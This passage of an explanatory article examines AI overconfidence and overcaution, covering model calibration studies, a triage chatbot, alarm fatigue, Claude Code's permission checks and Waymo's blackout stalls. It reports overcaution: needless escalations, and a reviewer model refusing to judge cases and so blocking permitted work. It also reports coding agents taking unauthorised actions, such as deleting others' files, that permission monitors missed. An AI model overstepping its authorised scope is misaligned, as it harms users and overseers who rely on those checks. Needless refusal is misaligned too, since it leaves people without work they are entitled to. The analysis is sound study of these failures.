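The researchers then inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated when it wasn't given the accuracy figure, for 304 combinations of model and case type. In 201 of them (66%), the model overestimated its accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 4 Maverick did so on 75% to 92% of case types. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident on most case types.

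GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average: it estimated its accuracy at 80%, and its actual accuracy was 78%. But its error ranged from 38 points of underconfidence on loans to 27 points of overconfidence on toxic comments. A company that used it for both could send too many loans to review and make too many wrong decisions about comments.

The 66% is good evidence that overconfidence is more common than underconfidence in these models, but it doesn't establish that most of their errors are bold. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, and still had a threshold above 100%. Taken at face value, those two figures mean it would escalate more than half of its decisions while greatly overrating its accuracy. The sample is also limited to small and mid-sized models, some of them old, and includes none of the late-2026 flagships.

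Kumaran and colleagues found a similar spread when they let models abstain without a set threshold. They first made each model answer a thousand multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with abstention allowed. The table shows the results for three models, including the confidence at which each was equally likely to answer or abstain.

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Right when it could abstain | Wrong when it could abstain | Abstained | Implicit threshold |
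| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | about 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | about 74% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | about 39% |

The prompt encouraged caution by telling the models that some questions might have no correct option, which was untrue, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Gemma still tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%, and it got nearly a third of all questions wrong. A fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained so rarely (4% of the time) that the researchers left it out of the analysis.

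By abstaining, GPT-4o missed about 34 right answers per hundred questions and avoided about 23 wrong ones. If a wrong answer is as bad as four handovers, as in the payroll office, abstaining was better, because the 23 mistakes would have been as bad as 92 handovers and avoiding them took only 57. If a wrong answer merely cancels out a right one, abstaining was worse, because it lowered the net score from 27 to 17. GPT-4o's caution is therefore an error in some jobs and sensible in others, as is Gemma's boldness.

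### One system, both errors

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions, was too bold with some patients and too cautious with others in the same test. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues reported this in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The researchers ran the main test in January 2026, days after the product launched.

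Clinicians wrote 60 patient descriptions, two for each of 30 cases. One included measurements such as blood tests and vital signs, and the other gave only symptoms and history. Three physicians settled the correct level of urgency for each. The researchers then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message contained a remark that might sway the judgement, such as someone playing down the symptoms. Using all 16 combinations with each description produced 960 responses. Every prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four urgency levels without asking questions first.

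Half of the descriptions had only one correct level, and the results for those were as follows.

| Correct advice | Responses | Right | Too low | Too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

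The chatbot was too cautious in 119 responses and too bold in 43. The bold errors were probably worse individually, because a patient with a worsening asthma attack who waits a day for a doctor could die. Of the cautious responses, 83 concerned patients who could have stayed at home, and the chatbot sent none of those patients to the emergency room (Healthcare Brew, 2026). The typical cautious error was therefore a needless appointment, though in 35 responses the chatbot sent people to the emergency room who could have waited a day or two for a doctor.

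The balance also depends on who asks. A referee in the *Peer Review File* (2026) pointed out that most people's questions are not urgent and that in a real emergency they are more likely to call an ambulance. Suppose 1,000 people who could safely stay at home used the chatbot for every 10 who needed the emergency room. At the measured rates, it would send about 650 people to a doctor needlessly and miss about 5 emergencies, or 130 needless appointments for each missed emergency. Most people would still think the missed emergencies worse, but where appointments are scarce, the needless ones could delay other patients' care.

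Missing information made the chatbot much more cautious with the mildest cases. It rated the urgency of 95.3% of them too high when the description had no measurements, and 34.4% when it had them. Measurements also made it less cautious in one emergency, diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes. The chatbot sent every patient with this condition to the emergency room when it had only their symptoms, but rated 5 of 16 too low when it also had laboratory results. In some of its explanations, it described those patients' vital signs or kidney function as reassuring.

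The safeguard for suicidal users was erratic too. For one patient who had identified a method of suicide, a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when the message left out laboratory results and in none when it included them.

The 52% figure for emergencies comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Another referee objected to this, and also argued that 960 responses overstated the size of the test because the variations hardly changed the answers. In reply, the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the chatbot got all 128 responses right. Across all six conditions, it missed 33 of 192, or 17%.

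The figure for mild cases has the same weakness, although it has attracted less criticism. It comes from four conditions. One is bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult, which the chatbot rated too high in 31 of 32 responses, although advising that person to see a doctor is not clearly a mistake.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the format of the test. The researchers gave the original descriptions to six other models. With the original prompt, those models rated 17% of cases too low on the four emergency descriptions behind the 52% figure. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers reworded the messages to sound like a patient and let the models answer freely, but it was 21% when the models had to give a one-letter answer to the same wording.

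Every free answer scored as a miss advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the graders had to score as "within 24–48 hours". Most of these answers also told the patient to go to the emergency room under certain conditions, such as a high glucose reading. The physician who checked a sample of the grading disagreed that the asthma patient had to go straight to the emergency room. The study cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders scored it, and it did not test ChatGPT Health itself. But it does show that 52% is not a dependable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies.

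OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower made a related complaint, telling Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". In a statement reported by Medical Economics, the company added that patients normally answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that real use would probably be no better, because patients give less complete information than clinicians do.

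Some evidence supports their view. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a trial in which language models judged written cases accurately but did much worse when members of the public supplied the information. That trial did not use ChatGPT Health, so it is still unclear whether conversation would have improved that system's advice. There is stronger evidence that one system can err in both directions. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let their six models answer all 60 descriptions freely, the graders recorded 137 ratings that were too low and 170 that were too high.

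### The errors that leave no record

All these tests can count cautious errors because the researchers knew the right answer to every case, including those the system declined. Kumaran and colleagues could count the right answers GPT-4o withheld only because they had already made it answer the same questions. This information is rarely available outside a test.

Wrong actions are easier to discover than needless caution. An underpaid employee may complain, and a patient who waited too long may turn up in hospital. Many wrong actions still go unnoticed, so records understate them too, but needless caution usually leaves no evidence at all. If a chatbot sends someone with a harmless sore throat to a doctor, the doctor finds nothing serious and the visit looks like a sensible precaution. If it refuses a question, the user goes elsewhere or gives up, and nobody learns what the answer would have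 been.

Over a hundred questions, the underconfident payroll assistant hands over 85 that it would have answered correctly, and the overconfident one gets 35 wrong. If staff notice 20 of the wrong answers, the company's records will show 20 errors from overconfidence and none from underconfidence. Incident reports and complaints about AI systems have the same bias, so they are a poor guide to how the two kinds of error compare. The experiments of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju avoid this bias because every case has a recorded human decision, so missing outcomes cannot explain their finding that most self-estimates were too high.

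The missing outcomes also make underconfidence harder to correct. The company can check the overconfident assistant's answers and find that only 65% are right. The underconfident assistant never answers its questions, so the company could collect outcomes for years without learning that its answers would have been right 85% of the time.

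## Do false alarms make people miss real ones?

False alarms, unlike most cautious errors, are often visible to the people who receive them. A nurse who hurries to a patient and finds nothing wrong may hurry less next time. This decline in response after many needless warnings is called alarm fatigue. If it is strong enough, an alarm that sounds too readily can leave more emergencies untreated than a less sensitive one that misses more of them.

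### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Suppose a hospital alarm detects 80% of emergencies and also sounds for 10% of patients who are not having one. If 2% of patients have an emergency, there are 200 emergencies among 10,000 patients, and the alarm sounds for 160 of them. It also sounds for 980 of the other 9,800 patients, so only 14% of its 1,140 alarms are true. The general formula is

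share of alarms that are true = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate),

where prevalence is the share of patients who have an emergency. At a prevalence of 1%, the same alarm would be right only about 7% of the time.

Most alarms can be false even if the system is perfectly calibrated, because a low threshold makes sense when a missed emergency is far worse than a wasted visit. A system that overstates danger produces even more false alarms.

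The next table compares this sensitive alarm with a stricter one, which detects 65% of emergencies and sounds for 2% of other patients. The response rates are assumptions, chosen to represent staff who act less often on an alarm that is usually wrong.

| Per 10,000 patients | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies detected, out of 200 | 160 | 130 |
| False alarms | 980 | 196 |
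| Share of alarms that are true | 14% | 40% |
| Share of alarms that staff act on (assumed) | 50% | 85% |
| Emergencies treated | 80 (40%) | about 110 (55%) |

The strict alarm detects fewer emergencies, but staff treat more patients with it. The cost model used for the payroll assistant cannot show this, because it assumes that somebody deals with every handover. If staff acted on every alarm and a missed emergency were as bad as 100 wasted visits, the sensitive alarm would have a lower total loss than the strict one (4,980 against 7,196). With the assumed response rates, the sensitive alarm's loss rises to about 12,500 and the strict alarm's to about 9,100. Staff would have to act on 69% of the sensitive alarm's alerts to treat as many patients as they do with the strict one.

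This calculation also assumes that staff ignore true and false alarms equally often. If they could tell the two apart at a glance, they could ignore half of the sensitive alarm's warnings and still reach all 160 patients. The share of all alarms that people ignore is therefore a poor measure of how they respond to true ones, which is what matters. The same is true of approval prompts in coding tools and banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

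### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency not to act while it is silent. A rational user's compliance should depend on how often alarms are true, and their reliance on how often silence means that nothing is wrong.

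When events are rare, making an alarm more sensitive reduces compliance much more than it increases reliance. In the hospital example, silence is correct 99.3% of the time with the strict alarm and 99.5% with the sensitive one, so staff have almost no extra reason to trust it. But the share of alarms that are true falls from 40% to 14%.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether false alarms do more harm than misses. They had 32 students use a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no alarm, and the others had an alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The two faulty alarms each made 32 errors, and the students knew which kind to expect.

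| Group | True alarms | False alarms | Failures without an alarm | Time to respond to a true alarm | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No alarm | n/a | n/a | 40 | 0.91 s (same trials) | 3.03 |
| Perfect alarm | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students whose alarm gave false warnings were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm. They also took more than four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students whose alarm missed failures, apparently because they checked the gauge first.

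Students who got frequent false alarms still reported 93% of real failures. The figure was about 96% in the group whose alarm missed most failures, because those students caught nearly all the missed ones themselves. False alarms mainly made students slower and led them to report failures that had not happened, since they accepted 35% of the false alarms. A delay of a second or so could matter to a pilot, but it is not the same as missing an emergency. The conditions were also fairly favourable, because 56% of the alarms in the false-alarm group were true and students had at least 18 seconds to respond.

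False alarms damaged reliance as well. The alarm prone to them never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever it was silent. Yet on silent trials they tracked the target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they were still checking the gauge. Misses reduced reliance but had no visible effect on compliance. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, recorded participants' eye movements during simulated drone flights. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms in that study also drew attention towards the gauges and away from other tasks.

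One possible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people come to distrust the whole system. Another is that frequent alarms are distracting in themselves. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It had only about eight students per group, so it shows the direction of the effects more reliably than their size.

### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false. Meteorologists call this share the false-alarm ratio. It differs from the false-alarm rate in the formula, which is the share of safe cases that set off an alarm.

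The best-known evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, in which Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After adjusting for other influences on casualties, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

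Simmons and Sutter found that changes in the false-alarm ratio and in how early warnings came had effects of about the same size. They therefore concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by issuing fewer warnings to reduce false alarms. In the hospital example, a stricter alarm helps a great deal only because the assumed response rates differ so much.

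Black and Ashley (2011) point out in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings* that the study used casualties as a substitute for observing how people responded to warnings, and that it has no direct evidence that false alarms made warnings less credible. In their data, a warning was in effect for about 76% of the 1,136 tornado deaths between 1986 and 2007, so issuing a warning is often not enough to prevent deaths.

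Disbelief is only one possible reason people don't take shelter after a warning. The Washington Times (2026) describes interviews with 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck Georgia in 2017. Nearly all of them had followed the forecasts and tried to respond, but many had no safe place to go. But after a devastating tornado hit Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the Weather Service found that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, The Christian Science Monitor, 2017).

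Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, doubt that false alarms have much effect on the public. They surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and compared their answers with their counties' warning records. A county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action after a warning.

On average, respondents estimated that 39% of warnings were false alarms, when the true average for their counties was about 87%, and their estimates were unrelated to the local figure. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action. When a warning proved false, people mostly felt relief and gratitude. 58% said false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 38% said they would second-guess future warnings.

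These answers depend on memory and good intentions, and Lim and colleagues discuss an earlier survey that found the opposite. Interviewers spoke to 804 people by phone within weeks of a particular storm, and those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. Lim and colleagues may also have had trouble detecting an effect, because about 30% of their respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false.

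The evidence from casualty figures that false alarms do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence from surveys that they don't. But if residents cannot tell whether their county has many false alarms or few, it is unclear how the false alarms would have caused the extra deaths.

### Sepsis alerts

The number of false alarms is clearer in hospitals. Hundreds of US hospitals have used a tool from Epic, a medical-records software company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an outside evaluation of the tool covering 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The tool sent alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

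With a prevalence of 6.6%, a detection rate of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, the formula predicts that 12% of alerts would be true. Patient Safety Solutions reports the same figure from the evaluation.

This tool produced many false alarms and also missed most cases, so its problem was not simply too much caution. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but caused even more misses. Only a tool that was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it could have reduced both. The figures also depend on how sepsis is defined. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

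Epic's second version raises fewer false alarms. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the tool detected 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients then developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version at the same detection rate.

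At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the tool wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. But 20% of its flags were right at MetroHealth, compared with 26% at Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

Staff can see far more false alerts than these figures suggest, because the tool recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. They would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number considerably, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether staff ignored the alerts or whether patients did better.

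### Ignored alerts and patients' outcomes

Doctors override most warnings about drugs. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites override rates of 49% to 96% for warnings about drug interactions. For allergy warnings, *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) reports that studies repeatedly find rates above 90%, but that prescribers considered most of the overrides appropriate. Prescribers may judge their own decisions generously, but the high rates alone don't show that they are missing real dangers. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) also warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care.

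Prescribers can be selective about which alerts they override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) counted 2,361 alerts warning that a patient had a gene variant that affects how the body breaks down common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Prescribers accepted 60% of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024, so there was no sign of growing fatigue. They accepted only 40% when the patient already had a record of such a drug, and the published counts imply that they accepted about 96% of the rest. Almost all of the overrides therefore involved patients with such a record, which gave the prescriber extra information but does not prove that the drug was safe for them.

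There is less evidence about patients' health, but alerts that are often false can still help. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. A warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. It also raised the median number of days patients were alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks from 22.5 to 24.1. In a Thai trial, an AI alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%.

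Larger non-randomised studies support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) used records from 718,000 English patients and found that, after adjusting for existing trends, deaths fell in two of three hospital groups when sepsis screening tools were introduced. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* (2026) reviews devices that monitor patients on ordinary wards. Of the 12 studies that measured deaths, five found better survival and seven found no significant change.

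In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), an AI system flagged 2,906 patients, and staff reassessed or treated 48% of them within a day, close to the response rate assumed for the sensitive alarm. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of that group and 2.07% of the others. However, staff chose whom to reassess, so the two groups may have differed from the start. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports a study of another sepsis system, TREWS, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. The same objection applies to that study. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for a randomised trial of AI cardiac-arrest alerts in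 several hospitals, which should give a more reliable answer.

Even good trials of this kind compare having an alert with not having one, so a hospital cannot learn from them whether a stricter threshold would have protected more patients.

### When false alarms weaken the response

The effect is clearest when alarms are frequent and people soon learn they were false. Students in the gauge experiment could hear 72 alarms in 40 minutes, and after every trial the screen showed whether they had been right. The average respondent to the tornado surveys lived in a county with about 13 warnings in five years, and may never have found out whether a tornado had formed a few miles away.

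The results for hospital staff are closer to those for the students. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports. It also compared the nurses at a single point in time, so busier wards or sicker patients could explain some of the difference.

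The work needed to check an alarm also matters. A doctor can dismiss a painkiller warning in seconds after seeing that the patient has taken the drug before. A sepsis alert may require an examination and blood tests, so busy staff cannot easily pick out the true ones. False alarms are then much more likely to delay or prevent treatment. Assigning someone to respond may help, as with the pharmacist in the emergency-department trial, but each alarm then takes up some of that person's time.

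Some hospitals have reduced their alerts and seen a better response. At one medical centre, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. The centre cut the number of alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted more of those that remained. If it removed only insignificant alerts, the clinically significant share would have risen from 8% to about 32%.

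A higher acceptance rate does not guarantee that more patients benefit, because some of the missing alerts may have been useful. Sheba Medical Center in Israel replaced fixed rules for drug warnings with a machine-learning system that produced almost 100 times fewer alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that these alerts were five times as clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes to prescriptions. If that last figure is a total, the new system led to more changes overall. If it is a rate per alert, the new system led to only about a twelfth as many changes overall, and the hospital would need to know how many of the lost changes would have protected a patient.

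## What goes wrong when an AI system asks people too often?

An AI system that asks for help too often can wear out people's attention or send more requests than the staff can handle. People whose attention is worn out reply quickly but stop reading what they approve. A similar loss of attention, alarm fatigue, makes hospital staff slower to act on alerts. When there are too few staff, requests queue up and even careful answers come too late. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue, but it does little good if they approve requests without reading them.

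### Approving without reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it normally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared people's answers to these requests with an automated check called auto mode. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

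A research vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts imply this breakdown:

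| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode alone would have stopped 937 commands. Adding the testers' review would have raised that to 943, a gain of about half a percentage point.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

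Fatigue can explain only part of this, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so some may have approved requests to get on with the task. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Unless the vendor placed the command at random, the testers who had already seen 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest.

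Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The 75-point gap is too large to dismiss for that reason, but developers protecting their own files might well catch more than 13.6%.

If the number of requests does cause the decline, needless requests make an agent less safe. Suppose one agent asks about every command, and a dangerous one comes up after 50 requests. The user stops it 5% of the time. Another agent asks so rarely that its users stay as alert as the testers were early on, and they stop 17% of the dangerous commands it asks about. It asks about only half of its dangerous commands, so its users stop 8.5% of the total. The second agent is safer even though it runs half of its dangerous commands without asking, but neither is safe enough to trust with anything important.

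### Habits outside the experiment

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they do read some of what it shows them. The comparison is imperfect because users may reject a plan just to ask for changes.

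Many users switch off permission requests, which suggests that agents ask too often. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips the checks. An agent that asks too often can therefore end up with no human review.

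Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

### Leaving the approval to a second model

Needless blocks burden people less in auto mode. The blocked agent usually looks for another way to do the job, and the system returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

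Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the trade-off behind an earlier version. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff. A slower stage that rechecked whatever the filter flagged cut needless blocks to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of missed dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17% in a sample of 52 cases where an agent had overstepped. Anthropic accepted this trade-off, though it acknowledged that the change was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

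*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of that earlier version by researchers at HKUST in Hong Kong and ETH Zurich, found much higher miss rates. It introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs or deleting old code branches. In each task the user's aim is clear, but the request leaves out something important, such as which items the agent may touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions. More than a third of all the actions that changed something never reached the check, which did not cover edits to files inside the project. Among the 160 actions it did examine, the check missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

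Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on a newer version of Claude Code. Its check blocked 11 of 24 unauthorised actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), a difference small enough to be chance. Two rival products, Codex and Qwen Code, blocked 7% and 20% of unauthorised actions.

The main cause was missing information. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but does not say that it may delete only the user's own. When the researchers added a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to touch and resubmitted the recorded actions, Claude Code's check missed 8% and needlessly blocked 2%.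 When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the benchmark's answers, so instructions from real users would probably be less complete.

A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues put Claude Opus 5.5 in charge of Claude Code's check, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, which would look like a large improvement on its own. But the model had refused to judge any case that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

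Neither study tested people on these tasks, and people might do better on them than in Anthropic's experiment. The commands in that experiment were clearly dangerous, so the check could spot them without private knowledge. On AmPermBench, the check often lacks information the user has, such as who owns which files. Asking the user once at the start what the agent may touch could therefore make better use of their attention than asking them to approve 50 commands. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the limits are unclear, but they did not measure how often an agent would need to ask.

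### How a queue grows

Even reviewers who never tire can answer only so many requests. Suppose requests arrive at random and the staff answer them in order. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from request to answer is

average time = 1/(capacity − arrivals),

where capacity is the number of requests the staff can answer per minute, arrivals are the requests per minute, and the time is in minutes. The table shows the results for a capacity of 100. Its last column gives the total delay, for everyone in the queue, that each additional request causes. This is capacity/(capacity − arrivals)².

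| Requests per minute | Average time to an answer | Total delay from one more request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.2 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 80 | 3 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 95 | 12 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 99 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 100 or more | grows without limit | n/a |

The model treats the staff as one very fast worker. In a real team, each request also takes as long as one person needs to answer it, but the wait before someone starts on it grows in much the same way.

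A needless request therefore does almost no harm on a quiet day but a great deal when the staff are nearly at capacity. A threshold that suits a quiet day is too strict when the queue is long, as the payroll company's 75% rule was during the backlog.

When requests exceed the staff's capacity, the delays also continue after the surge ends. If staff can handle 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive each minute for half an hour, 600 are waiting at the end, and a new one waits six minutes. If arrivals then drop to 80 a minute, the staff need another half hour to clear the backlog.

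### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) wrote that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars sat at intersections, adding to the congestion. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such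 as heavy traffic. Waymo had at first withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

Much of the caution seems to have come from a rule that no longer suited the company's size. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when the service was new, and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. That suggests a strict threshold for asking more than a miscalibrated confidence estimate, although Waymo has not published the cars' confidence. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the requests were needless. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including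 Waymo, answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its workers step in.

Officials described the consequences at a city hearing in March 2026. At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge in requests from cars also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

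Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that the scale of the blackout and the system's "cautious approach" to dark traffic signals had together caused the problem, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo apologised but would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

Even infrequent requests from each car would have been enough to overwhelm the staff. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each answer took a minute, the assistants could handle 70 requests a minute, but 800 of the cars each asking once every ten minutes would send 80.

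Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once. He said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants the US government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Both think companies with large fleets should have to meet extra conditions.

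The formula depends only on the gap between capacity and arrivals, so a company can add staff or reduce requests. Extra staff for a blackout would have little to do on ordinary days, whereas dropping needless confirmations would help every day. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith warns that a blackout could also cut off communication with the cars, in which case extra staff would be no use. Smith also points out that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. A blocked car may get its answer and still be unable to move until someone has helped the car in front.

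### Why shared doubt is worse than scattered doubt

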